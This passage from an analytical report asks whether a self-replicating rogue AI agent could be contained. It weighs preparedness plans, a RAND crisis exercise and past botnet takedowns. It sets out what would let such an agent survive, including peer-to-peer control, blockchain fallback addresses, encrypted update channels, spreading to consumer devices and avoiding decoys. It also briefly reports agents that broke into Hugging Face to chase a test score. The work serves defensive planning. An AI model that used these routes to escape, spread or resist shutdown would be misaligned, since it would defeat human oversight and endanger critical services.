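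Much of the disagreement depends on what "stopped" means. If sceptics mean that defenders could keep the population small and limit the damage, they may be describing the same outcome as METR, in which a few hidden clusters survive. If they mean that defenders could remove every copy, they contradict Ladish and need more support than the objections to Anthropic's experiments. Even if Martin and Kurtzer are right about what those experiments failed to show, that doesn't settle whether anyone could remove an agent that had already spread.

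## The case that preparation would decide the outcome

Other researchers think containment would depend less on the internet itself than on what governments, companies and hospitals had arranged before an outbreak. They accept that resilient infrastructure would give a rogue agent places to survive, but argue that it would also let defenders disconnect part of a network, keep essential services running without that part, and restore it from clean copies. Defenders who had planned for this might be able to remove an agent that they otherwise could not.

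The idea predates the incidents of 2026. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined whether the US federal government could detect and respond to AI threats, including a loss of control, and drew on pandemic planning and counter-terrorism. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommended better protection of model weights, among other measures. China's emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

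### How resilience helps defenders

Suppose a hospital suspects that an agent is on its network. If its pharmacy and patient records depend on a live connection to outside suppliers, disconnecting could harm patients, and managers may delay it while the agent spreads. If the hospital keeps separate copies of its records and its staff have practised working on paper, it can disconnect the same afternoon and keep treating patients while it rebuilds its machines.

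CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, began asking for this kind of planning in May 2026 through an initiative called CI Fortify. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* describes its two goals, isolation and recovery. Isolation means deliberately disconnecting from outside suppliers and running without reliable internet or phone service. Recovery means restoring damaged systems while still isolated. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports that operators are to plan for a case in which they can't trust their suppliers and an attacker is already inside. The American hospitals' association, AHA (2026), welcomed the guidance, which includes practising the switch to manual systems. CISA had hostile states in mind, but the ability to run disconnected would help a hospital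 whoever or whatever had attacked it.

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, give similar advice but start from a much gloomier view. They write about agents that states build for cyberattacks and might lose control of. They think that once such an agent had spread, defenders might never be certain they had removed all of it. They therefore want water and power systems that people can run by hand, networks divided so that an intruder can't move from one part to the next, and non-digital backups, such as paper records and manual signalling. These measures would work even if the agent survived elsewhere, so someone could agree with Ladish that nobody could shut it down and still think preparation would greatly reduce the harm.

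Reducing redundancy in infrastructure would take away some of an agent's hiding places, but it would also make each of the defenders' measures more damaging. A network with no spare routes is harder to clean, because cutting off an infected section also cuts off every healthy section that connects through it.

Preparation matters because officials have to decide whether a shutdown is worth the harm it does. Suppose an unchecked outbreak would cost *H*, and a shutdown would prevent all of that but cost *C*. Ordering the shutdown makes sense if the probability that the threat is real is greater than *C*/*H*. If *H* is $200 billion and *C* is $100 billion, officials need to be more than 50% sure. If backups and manual systems cut *C* to $10 billion, the threshold falls to 5%, and officials can act while the evidence is still weak. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026)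 likewise argues that leaders are more likely to authorise drastic measures if they expect society to cope with them.

However, some kinds of redundancy don't help defenders. A system that automatically copies every change to a second site will copy the intruder too. A backup helps only if it predates the break-in, so a company that keeps backups for 30 days and discovers an agent 60 days after it broke in may have no clean backup left. Defenders need long-term offline backups, which cost money and don't help with day-to-day operations.

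### Costly recovery and impossible recovery

In May 2026, Gruetzemacher published a framework intended to match preparations to emergencies. It builds on a classification in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) and covers only cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

That distinction is the first of the framework's three levels. Gruetzemacher separates the two cases because they call for different work. If recovery would be extremely costly, people need a response plan for stopping the system, removing it and repairing the damage. If recovery would be impossible, a response plan is useless, and the only worthwhile work is to make the situation less likely. Gruetzemacher calls this preventive work resilience, along with efforts to help society withstand a shutdown.

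Preparation could make recovery possible, though extremely costly, where it would otherwise be impossible. If robots had hardware that shut them down unless people regularly renewed a cryptographic authorisation, an agent that seized a fleet of them would eventually lose it. If every large power station had a physical shutdown that no software could override, people could still cut the power after losing control of the computers. The distinction between impossible and extremely costly recovery is more useful for planning than during an incident, when officials may be unable to tell which they are facing and could give up too early.

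At the second level, Gruetzemacher divides the recoverable cases into adversarial ones, in which an AI system works against human control, and accidental ones, such as many automated systems reacting to each other too fast for anyone to intervene. An adversary adapts, so people should tighten measures step by step and keep them in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. An accident may end once something breaks the connection between the systems, so automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on a falling stock market, may be enough. The third level matches each type to measures of three degrees of severity:

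| Class | Reach of the measures | Adversarial case | Accidental case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Cloud regions and networks | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks |
| 2 | Power and industrial production | Shutting down critical infrastructure despite catastrophic harm | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

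A self-replicating agent would normally count as adversarial, but the category doesn't fit perfectly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing a test score, and an agent might resist removal for equally mundane reasons. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the types can overlap and that the framework doesn't explain how to tell them apart when an incident begins.

Within the adversarial type, the framework distinguishes a capable agent that has just escaped from a large population of weaker ones. The newly escaped agent still depends on identifiable computers, and Gruetzemacher describes this period as a short window of vulnerability. Advance planning would probably be most valuable during this window. If the number of copies doubles every three days, a team that starts work after a week faces about five copies, while one that spends a month agreeing on who is in charge faces about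 a thousand.

The framework is weaker against an agent that has spread to consumer devices, as Gruetzemacher concedes a sophisticated one might. Class 1 measures work only if the agent depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach. If it doesn't, the authorities would have to choose between Class 1 measures, which would miss many copies, and Class 2 measures, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

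Even after containment, defenders would have to remove the surviving copies before they could safely lift the restrictions. The surest remedy would be to keep networks disconnected indefinitely or replace the equipment. Gruetzemacher thinks governments are unlikely to do either unless the damage has come close to threatening human survival. Much would therefore depend on whether hospitals and power companies could keep operating offline until the copies were removed, since being able to manage for a few days would help little if removal took months.

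### Technical work before an outbreak

Defenders can also make an outbreak less likely and easier to fight, for example by delaying the spread of dangerous models. A developer can limit how much data leaves the data centre that holds its weights. Under a limit of 50 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to take a ten-terabyte model. By then the developer would probably have noticed the theft, or a better model would have replaced the one being stolen. But the limit does nothing about open-weight models, so it can only delay the spread.

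Defenders could use that time to fix flaws in their software, and AI has made finding and repairing them much cheaper. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, autonomous systems found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted and fixed 68%, at an average of $152 and 45 minutes per task. However, a repair only protects a machine once its owner installs it. According to Verizon's figures for 2024, organisations took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting. That is nearly as long as the 60 days in which an agent might reach a million copies. Hospitals are often slow because they can't switch off medical systems to update them, which is another reason to have spare systems.

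An agent running on several cloud services might leave only a small part of the evidence with each, so companies would need to cooperate to detect it. They could agree in advance to pool reports of suspicious agents, and could also set up decoy computers that no legitimate user has reason to touch. Once they had found an agent, cloud providers could respond in stages, first suspending its credentials or slowing its GPUs, and cutting power to a cluster only if the evidence was strong. Hardly anyone has tried these measures against a capable agent that was trying to survive, and attackers may learn to avoid decoys.

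Some of this is becoming official advice. In October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling rogue AI agents, from preparation to recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). Gruetzemacher puts more of the burden on AI developers, arguing that without significant regulation, they are probably the only people who could stop an adversarial incident before it needed more than Class 0 measures.

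### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times to try to find out what officials would want in such a crisis. Of the 50 participants in all, 17 were current or former US government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the President in a crisis, in a scenario set 12 to 18 months in the future.

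In the first half, participants learned that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were under way around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

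Participants couldn't settle on a strategy before they knew the cause, because the best response to one culprit would have ruled out the best response to another. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue agent was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks before the agent spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it to coordinate a shutdown.

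Participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. This is some of the better support for preparing, because a government could take these steps during the days it was still arguing about the cause. But participants didn't know which infrastructure to unplug first, or whether the government could shut down particular systems without shutting down everything. They wanted backups for finance, food and health care, and a channel to Beijing that both sides had set up beforehand.

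In two of the runs, some participants thought civilians might help by destroying machines that could be dangerous, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported in October that AI companies were planning for a public backlash after a disaster.

Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue agent as widespread as the one in the scenario. This is little evidence of whether real agents could spread that far, since the organisers had written the spread into the script. The exercise is better evidence that experienced officials and analysts wanted tools and plans they believed the United States didn't have. Smith and colleagues suggested running it again with some of those tools available. That would come closer to testing whether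 preparation makes a difference, although the organisers would still have to decide how well each tool worked.

### Untested plans and missing agreements

The claim that preparation decides the outcome is hard to disprove, because someone could blame any failure on poor preparation. It becomes useful only when it is specific enough to test, for example by measuring how long a water company can run without outside connections. CISA had started such assessments by May 2026, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that they were still in a pilot phase. Guidance is further along, and in July CISA (2026) announced joint advice with Australia on isolating vital systems in a crisis. Gruetzemacher warns that defences designed to stop human attackers may be too weak against an advanced AI system.

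Dubber and Lazar admit that most of their advice is old. Security experts have recommended divided networks and offline backups for years, but many organisations still don't have them because of the cost, the complexity or too much faith in their existing defences. If the outcome depends on preparation, this record is a reason for pessimism. The best-prepared organisations might avoid serious harm while an agent established itself on everyone else's machines.

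International cooperation is a larger gap. Gruetzemacher leaves it out of the framework but acknowledges that no country could manage a widely distributed agent alone without violating the sovereignty of others. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) found that on the open internet nobody has the standing to enforce a shutdown of agents across different organisations' systems. Companies know how to halt or roll back their own systems, but they have no arrangement for doing so together. It is also unclear what legal protection a company would have if it triggered a wider halt over a false alarm.

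Governments could negotiate some of this in advance. Chatham House, a British think tank, favours protocols that international organisations can activate in a crisis without waiting for states to reach a consensus. This would help with the delay, but the RAND exercise suggests that mistrust would be a harder problem. Countries would most need to cooperate in the first days of an outbreak, when they might still suspect each other of having caused it. A government that believed China was attacking it might ignore a protocol that required it to share details of its weakened networks with Beijing.

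## Whether taking out the control servers would be enough

Police forces and technology companies were taking down botnets long before the current worries about self-replicating AI. Like a dispersed agent, a botnet has no single owner who can turn it off, but defenders have stopped several large ones, at least for a time. They usually cut the infected machines off from whoever was giving the orders, which is much quicker than cleaning the machines one by one.

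### How defenders cut off a botnet

A device in an ordinary botnet does little by itself. It periodically contacts a command server for instructions or a newer version of the malware, then runs what it receives. To find the server, the device needs either the server's numerical internet address or a domain name, which the internet's directory converts into that address. Defenders can target either the server or the domain name.

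To disable a server, defenders need the cooperation of the company that hosts it. In October 2020, a US federal court granted Microsoft an order against TrickBot, a botnet that criminals used to steal bank logins and deliver ransomware. According to Microsoft's *New action to combat ransomware ahead of U.S. elections* (2020), the order allowed the company and its partners to disable the servers' addresses, make their contents inaccessible, suspend all services to the operators and stop them from leasing more servers. But operators typically control botnets through several tiers of command devices, according to the US Department of Justice's indictment of the alleged leader of another botnet, Qakbot. Seizing the tier nearest the victims may therefore leave the others intact.

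To take over a domain name, defenders go to its registry, the organisation that keeps the official list of names with a given ending, such as .com or .in. A court can order the registry to block a name or hand it over. Defenders can then point the name at their own server, so that infected machines connect to it instead of the criminals' server. This technique, called sinkholing, also gives defenders a list of infected machines, which they can pass to internet providers and owners.

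The malware stays on the machines, so sinkholing works only while defenders control the domain names. The Srizbi botnet, which sent spam, lost its control servers in late 2008. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, says the security firm FireEye then registered the domain names Srizbi's machines would look for next. This worked for about two weeks, but FireEye couldn't afford to continue indefinitely, and the criminals regained control.

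### Changing names and peer-to-peer control

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, made this kind of blocking far more laborious. Infected machines generated 250 new domain names every day and tried to contact them. The worm's author could reach the machines by registering just one of these names, so defenders had to deny the author all of them. Researchers worked out the algorithm, and an informal coalition of companies, academics and registries, later known as the Conficker Working Group, began registering or blocking the names in advance.

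The author responded in early 2009 with a version that produced 50,000 domain names a day, of which each machine tried 500. The names had 110 endings. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) recounts that staff at ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, began contacting the registry for each ending. Most of the endings belonged to particular countries. SecurityWeek notes that the registries for these generally had no formal relationship with ICANN, and that local laws sometimes made blocking difficult. The group had less than three weeks to organise this but still blocked a large share of the names.

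Zeigast's slides about the effort, *Conficker Sinkhole*, treat anything short of complete success as failure. On the numbers alone, this is too strict. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names each day, so if the defenders had missed one name, about 1% of the machines would have contacted Conficker's author that day. But if they had missed one name every day for a month, about 26% of the machines would have made contact at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰). Machines running the new version could also pass updates to each other, so the author might have needed to reach only a few.

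In a peer-to-peer botnet, infected devices receive commands from each other, and there may be no server or domain name whose removal would cut off the rest. Some members of the Conficker Working Group suspected that the 50,000 domain names were a decoy to exhaust them, and that the worm's author mainly intended to use the peer-to-peer channel.

Peer-to-peer botnets can be beaten, though it takes more preparation. Gameover Zeus stole banking passwords and caused more than $100 million in losses, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*. In *Assistant Attorney General Leslie R. Caldwell Delivers Remarks*, Caldwell described the 2014 takedown. On 7 May, Ukrainian police seized and copied important servers in Kyiv and Donetsk. Prosecutors obtained sealed charges against the alleged administrator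 on 19 May, and on 28 May a court allowed them to redirect the infected machines to a substitute server. Starting that Friday, police in seven countries seized more servers while the FBI and its partners redirected the infected machines. The criminals tried to keep control throughout the weekend, but by the end of it they had lost more than 300,000 machines.

Caldwell said that seizures alone would not have been enough, because criminals can quickly set up servers elsewhere. However, Gameover Zeus was only partly decentralised. It still had servers that Caldwell called its backbone, and copying some of them three weeks beforehand presumably helped the investigators. They would have had less to use against a botnet without such servers.

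The operators of the Glupteba botnet found another way to survive losing their servers. They stored replacement addresses on a public blockchain, a record of transactions that thousands of independently run computers copy and that nobody can edit afterwards. If the usual servers stopped answering, infected machines looked there for new ones. Defenders could take down each new server but couldn't delete its address from the blockchain. Google wrote in *New action to combat cyber crime* (December 2021) that its action had removed the operators' control "for now", and that the blockchain would let the botnet recover more quickly.

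### Six takedowns compared

| Botnet and date of action | Size | How it received orders | What defenders did | Who had to cooperate | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, from early 2009 | 5–13 million computers | Changing domain names, later also peer-to-peer | Registered or blocked names in advance | Microsoft, ICANN, registries in over 100 countries | Author made brief use of some machines; millions remained infected |
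| Gameover Zeus, May–June 2014 | 500,000 to 1 million computers | Peer-to-peer, with some servers | Seized servers and redirected machines | US courts, police in over 10 countries, security firms | Six weeks later, nearly all active machines still out of criminals' control; infections down 31% |
| TrickBot, October 2020 | Over 1 million devices since 2016 | Command servers, including hijacked routers | Disabled 120 of 128 known servers | A US court, hosting and telecoms companies | New servers within days; over 140,000 victims in about a year |
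| Emotet, January 2021 | 1.6 million computers | Several hundred servers | Took over servers and sent an uninstaller | Authorities in at least eight countries | Returned after ten months, on a smaller scale |
| Glupteba, December 2021 | About 1 million computers | Command servers, with a blockchain backup | Took down servers, closed accounts and sued | Hosting companies, Cloudflare, a US court | New campaign after six months; infections down 78% after a year |
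| Qakbot, August 2023 | Over 700,000 computers | Tiers of command servers | Redirected machines and sent an uninstaller | Authorities in seven countries | Group switched to other attacks; botnet reportedly back in three months |

The sizes are only roughly comparable. TrickBot's figure of one million is a total over four years, while Emotet's 1.6 million internet addresses were counted over less than ten months. Most of the figures also come from the organisations that carried out the takedowns, which had an interest in reporting success.

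Still, none of these actions alone permanently stopped the operators, and some delayed them far longer than others. TrickBot's operators recovered fastest, although the effort against them went well at first. Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) reports that defenders initially found 69 servers and disabled 62. The operators tried to add 59 more, and the defenders disabled all but one of those. One hosting provider acted within six minutes of hearing from them. The seven original servers still running were hijacked devices such as routers, which internet providers had to clean without cutting off their customers. CyberScoop's *TrickBot really is on the run after Microsoft, Cyber Command disruption* (2020) reports that US military hackers were also attacking the botnet.

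But Microsoft had designed the campaign to protect the US election on 3 November, and had promised to keep returning to court until then. The Record's *TrickBot gang shuts down botnet after months of inactivity* (2022) reports that the botnet had new servers within days and was attacking again within weeks. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security firm Check Point counted more than 140,000 victims over the following 11 months, and found that TrickBot was the most widespread malware in three of those months. They said that taking down a botnet is easier than keeping it down. This suggests that defenders would have to keep going for as long as the operators did. It isn't strong evidence that seizing servers can't work, since the defenders kept pace while they were trying hardest.

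### Using the botnet's own updates

The police who took down Emotet, a botnet that criminals hired to deliver other malware, did more than disable its servers. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes how they gained control of several hundred servers and took the network down from the inside. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, they replaced the malware on some of those servers with their own file. Infected machines downloaded the file as a routine update, and it cut them off from the criminals. German police used the same infrastructure to uninstall Emotet on 25 April 2021.

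The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) reports that the mass uninstall effectively wiped out the whole botnet, but Emotet returned that November. TrickBot was still running on many machines, and its operators used it to install a new version of Emotet. According to Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken*, analysts at the firm AdvIntel thought the Conti ransomware gang played a large part in the revival.

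*Emotet Redux* (Black Lotus Labs, 2022) counted about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries between Emotet's return and March 2022, or 8% of the number before the takedown. Ladutska and colleagues, who measured the volume of Emotet's activity instead, put the recovery at half or more of the January 2021 level. On either measure, the takedown had set the operators back by more than ten months.

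The people behind Emotet still had the program, and their partners had access to machines, so its return did not depend on a copy that the police had missed. Segerie and Gedeon have a similar worry about open-weight models. In Emotet's case, people also had a strong financial motive to start again.

The FBI did much the same to Qakbot in August 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes how agents redirected the botnet's traffic through their own servers, which instructed infected machines to download an uninstaller. They also seized $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. The department later alleged in an indictment that the group behind Qakbot had continued without a botnet until at least January 2025 by tricking employees into giving it access to their companies' systems. Lyons, reporting on the indictment, wrote that the botnet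 itself was back after three months. Both accounts could be true if the botnet returned on a small scale. Having to deceive employees one company at a time would be a considerable setback for a group that once controlled 700,000 machines.

Defenders could not have sent a command to remove Conficker from infected computers, because its author had used encryption to stop anyone else who registered one of its domain names from issuing commands. The working group could still monitor connections from millions of infected computers and block the author from reaching most of them.

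### Arrests and cleaning

It is hard to tell from these cases how much arrests help, because police rarely reached the people in charge. US authorities charged and detained two TrickBot programmers in 2021, but The Record reports that the leadership remained intact. Police arrested two people over Emotet, according to HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* (2021). Prosecutors charged Evgeniy Bogachev, of Anapa, Russia, with running Gameover Zeus, but had to ask Russian police to act. Nobody had publicly identified Conficker's author by the time of the Rendon Group's review.

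Arresting the leaders might not be enough either. Ladutska and colleagues describe TrickBot as the successor to Dyre, malware whose operators the Russian authorities had arrested, and note that the two programs shared a lot of code. TrickBot's own operators shut it down in February 2022, 16 months after the outside attempt to do so. By then, security products had become good at recognising it and Conti had hired several of its senior people.

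Google sued two people it identified as Glupteba's operators and believed were in Russia, partly to make other criminals wary of dealing with them, and won a default judgment. Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet* reports that the number of infected machines had fallen by 78% in a year, although the operators were active again on other platforms. SecurityWeek describes research by the security firm Nozomi, which found that a new and much larger campaign had begun in June 2022. The findings don't necessarily conflict, because Nozomi judged the campaign's size largely by the number of blockchain addresses in use, while Google counted infected machines. Nozomi could trace Glupteba's past campaigns because the botnet kept its backup addresses on a public blockchain, where defenders could read them but not remove them.

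Cleaning infected machines was slow wherever defenders couldn't send an uninstaller. Six weeks after the Gameover Zeus operation, the U.S. Department of Justice reported in *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* that nearly all the active infected machines were communicating only with the substitute server. But internet providers and owners had cleaned fewer than a third of the infected machines. Brett Stone-Gross, a researcher at one of the firms that helped with the operation, told eWEEK in *Law Enforcement Crackdown Targets Gameover Botnet, Cryptolocker* that nothing prevented the criminals from building a new botnet from scratch.

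On this evidence, disabling servers or buying up domain names gains days or weeks unless defenders keep doing it. Controlling the channel through which machines receive updates can gain months, because the operators have to infect machines again. Six cases are too few to be sure of this, and the botnets differed in other ways, including how much help their operators had.

### The operations of 2025 and 2026

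Police now return to the same targets repeatedly. Operation Endgame, an international campaign, began in May 2024. Its second major phase, in May 2025, targeted malware including Qakbot and TrickBot, according to Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and malware. In November 2025, a third phase took down or disrupted more than 1,025 servers used by three malware networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Endgame 3.0 Dismantles Three Major Malware Networks*. Greek authorities had already arrested the main suspect behind one of the networks on 3 November, according to the Canadian police force, a partner in the operation (RCMP, 2025). By then, DanaBot and some other targets of the earlier phases had resurfaced, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*.

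The largest recent action against hijacked household devices came on 19 March 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes how authorities seized domain names and servers belonging to four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Together they had infected more than three million devices, mostly video recorders, webcams and routers. The operators rented out the devices for attacks that overwhelm a target with traffic, and some attacks reached a record 30 terabits per second. Police in Canada and Germany acted against the suspected operators at the same time, and about twenty companies helped, including Amazon, Google and Cloudflare.

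Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Kimwolf grew out of Aisuru in October 2025. In January 2026, the security firm Synthient published the flaw that Kimwolf was using to spread. This slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but rival botnets copied its approach and competed for the same devices. Taking down one botnet may therefore help its competitors if the devices remain as easy to hijack.

### Whether an agent would behave like a botnet

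Most of these botnets needed people to spread them. Emotet and Qakbot reached new victims mainly through waves of malicious email, and Google's *Disrupting the Glupteba operation* describes how Glupteba's operators paid others to distribute it. Cutting off the operators therefore also did much to stop new infections. A self-replicating agent would not need anyone to spread it, so Conficker is the best comparison in this respect.

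Conficker's first two versions spread from machine to machine without instructions. The working group blocked their domain names throughout most of 2009, yet a year after the worm appeared, between 5 and 13 million computers still had one of these versions, and the number was not falling. The more advanced version had 50,000 domain names and a peer-to-peer channel for receiving updates, but it shrank from over a million internet addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December. The early versions probably held up, even with their domain names blocked, because they could still infect new machines. The Rendon Group lists several ways for them to do this, but lists only ways for the advanced version to receive updates.

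So taking out command servers would probably not contain an agent that spreads by itself, even if it had them. The comparison with Conficker has limits, because Conficker infected millions of neglected Windows computers, many of them running pirated software, whereas a full copy of an agent needs a much more powerful machine. But it is evidence against the idea that isolated copies would simply die out.

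Conficker's cut-off machines did little harm because they were waiting for orders. In April 2009, its author reached some of those running the advanced version and installed a program that pressed their owners to buy fake anti-virus software, then removed itself after a few weeks. A thick copy of an agent has its own model, so it could keep working without orders. Sinkholing might still stop such copies from coordinating, just as losing their message board might have hindered the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

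Thin copies are much more like ordinary bots, because defenders could target the computers that supply their inference as they have targeted command servers. If Amodei's botnet consisted mostly of simple devices, defenders could cut off those devices by the usual methods, though the agents directing them would try to regain control.

Defenders would lose some useful tools if there were no human operator. They couldn't arrest a self-directed agent or win damages from it, and it wouldn't leave for a better job, as TrickBot's senior staff did. It would need only enough money to pay for its computing power, so making crime less lucrative might not discourage it. But the comebacks in these cases also depended on people, who set up the replacement servers, rewrote the malware and made deals with other gangs. Conficker's author released five versions in under five months, several of them in response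 to defenders. After the last one, most of the infected machines sat idle.

An agent would have to do the operators' work itself. If it could, each surviving thick copy would be both an infected machine and an operator, so defenders would have no smaller group of operators to target. The agent might also recover faster than people do. Glupteba's operators took six months to build a new campaign and Emotet's took ten to return, and they may have spent some of that time avoiding the police or finding new partners. If the agent couldn't do an operator's job, its remaining copies might be as widespread as Conficker's but do about as little.

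A rogue agent would also start without the criminals' connections. Emotet came back on machines that TrickBot had already infected. During the 2020 takedown of TrickBot, its operators turned to a competing gang for help. The Record cites an estimate by the firm Hold Security that TrickBot's operators spent more than $20 million on infrastructure in a single year. An agent with no money or contacts would have to break into every machine itself. But much of this help is for sale, and someone renting out hijacked devices may not know or care whether the customer is a person. A human sponsor could also supply the connections, though the police could arrest that person.

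The method that worked best against Emotet and Qakbot relied on infected machines accepting a file from servers they trusted. Defenders couldn't use it against an agent whose copies never exchanged updates, but those copies also couldn't share what they learned about getting past defences. Copies that did share improvements would need a channel, which defenders might be able to take over unless the agent protected it as well as Conficker's author did. Without control of such a channel, defenders would have to remove the software from each machine, a job that botnet takedowns mostly allowed them to put off.

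## Whether every copy could be removed

Disabling command servers wouldn't stop the thick copies of an agent, so somebody would have to remove them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* argues that when an agent spreads by itself, "every copy must be disabled". That is necessary to eradicate the agent, but not to contain it.

To remove a program permanently, someone has to find the infected machine, have the means and the legal right to change it, delete the program and anything that would reinstall it, and close the security gap that let it in. If that gap stays open, another copy may break in the same day. Four families of malware, all found on household or small-office devices, show how this work goes wrong.

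### Malware that came back

Mirai, a worm that appeared in August 2016, could be removed from a device by switching it off and on again. It infected cameras, video recorders and home routers that still had their factory-set passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, tracked the worm for seven months, partly by monitoring 4.7 million internet addresses for its attempts to find new victims. The number of infected devices doubled every 75 minutes at first and reached about 64,500 within 20 hours. In September, between 200,000 and 300,000 devices were infected.

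Restarting an infected camera removed Mirai but left the password unchanged, so the camera stayed clean only until another infected device found and reinfected it. Restarting every infected device at the same moment would have eliminated Mirai until someone released it again, but nobody could organise that.

At the end of September, someone published Mirai's source code. Antonakakis and colleagues later collected 1,028 samples of the worm, which had developed into dozens of variants, and found 33 groups of control servers with no shared infrastructure. This suggests that several operators were competing for the same devices. One variant could infect home routers that the original could not, and in late November it helped push the number of infected devices to a peak of 600,000. By then, arresting Mirai's author would not have ended the outbreak, and the same would be true of an agent built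 on an open-weight model.

VPNFilter was harder to remove. US authorities attributed it to Russian state hackers in May 2018, when it was on hundreds of thousands of routers and storage devices. Restarting a device removed the malware's second stage, which could steal data and carry out attacks, but the first stage survived and could download the second again. The FBI seized a domain name that the first stage relied on and asked owners everywhere to restart their devices. According to the Justice Department, the restarted devices would then contact an FBI server, which would record their addresses so that internet providers and others could help remove the malware.

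The restart was only a temporary fix, because complete removal required an update from the manufacturer. Shadowserver, the nonprofit that distributed the addresses, explains this in *VPNFilter* and thought such updates might be unlikely on many poorly managed devices. That August, a US official said the Russian military was still inside hundreds of thousands of routers. Defense One's *Russian Military Spy Software is on Hundreds of Thousands of Home Routers* (2018) reports that the National Security Agency considered the rest of the clean-up a job for device makers and the public.

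The number of infected devices fell slowly. Shadowserver (2022) recorded a peak of 14,966 addresses contacting the substitute server on one day in July 2018. In January 2021, Trend Micro put the number at 5,447. If the decline had been steady, the average infection would have lasted about two and a half years after the peak. Trend Micro expected some infections to last until people replaced the hardware. Many owners couldn't install an update because their internet provider had supplied the router and kept the login details. In a test, 363 of the devices still responded in a way that would have let anyone who understood the malware take them over.

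The attackers had meanwhile moved on to Cyclops Blink, which Shadowserver describes as a more advanced replacement for VPNFilter. Cyclops Blink had been active since at least June 2019 and could survive a restart. When Western governments exposed it in February 2022, Shadowserver sent warnings about 1,573 probable infections in 70 countries. In April, two weeks after US authorities announced that they had acted against it, 511 addresses still appeared infected.

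The KV botnet consisted of hundreds of routers in American homes and small offices that Chinese state hackers had taken over to hide where their attacks came from. Most of the routers were so old that their makers no longer issued security updates. In December 2023, with a court's permission, the FBI deleted the malware from the routers and blocked their connections to the botnet. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, published the following month, an owner who restarted a router would undo the block and leave the router open to reinfection.

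The hackers tried to rebuild the botnet almost at once. *KV-botnet*, a report by Lumen, a telecoms company that was tracking them, says they contacted 3,045 devices between 8 and 11 December, including about a third of all the firewalls of one NetGear model on the internet. About a fifth of the 3,045 were in contact with the hackers' server on more than one day, which Lumen took as a sign of reinfection. Lumen blocked traffic to the botnet's servers, including a backup set the hackers had just started using, and early in 2024 it judged the main part of the botnet inert. Cleaning therefore worked, but it may not have been enough without the blocking.

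A sister network called JDY shrank from about 1,500 devices to 650 while the hackers focused on other work. By June 2026, Lumen counted more than 1,500 again. JDY had once consisted of two Cisco router models and now included devices from at least seven manufacturers. The FBI apparently hadn't targeted JDY or cleaned its devices, so its return is weak evidence against the FBI's method, but it shows how quickly a remnant left in place can spread to new kinds of hardware.

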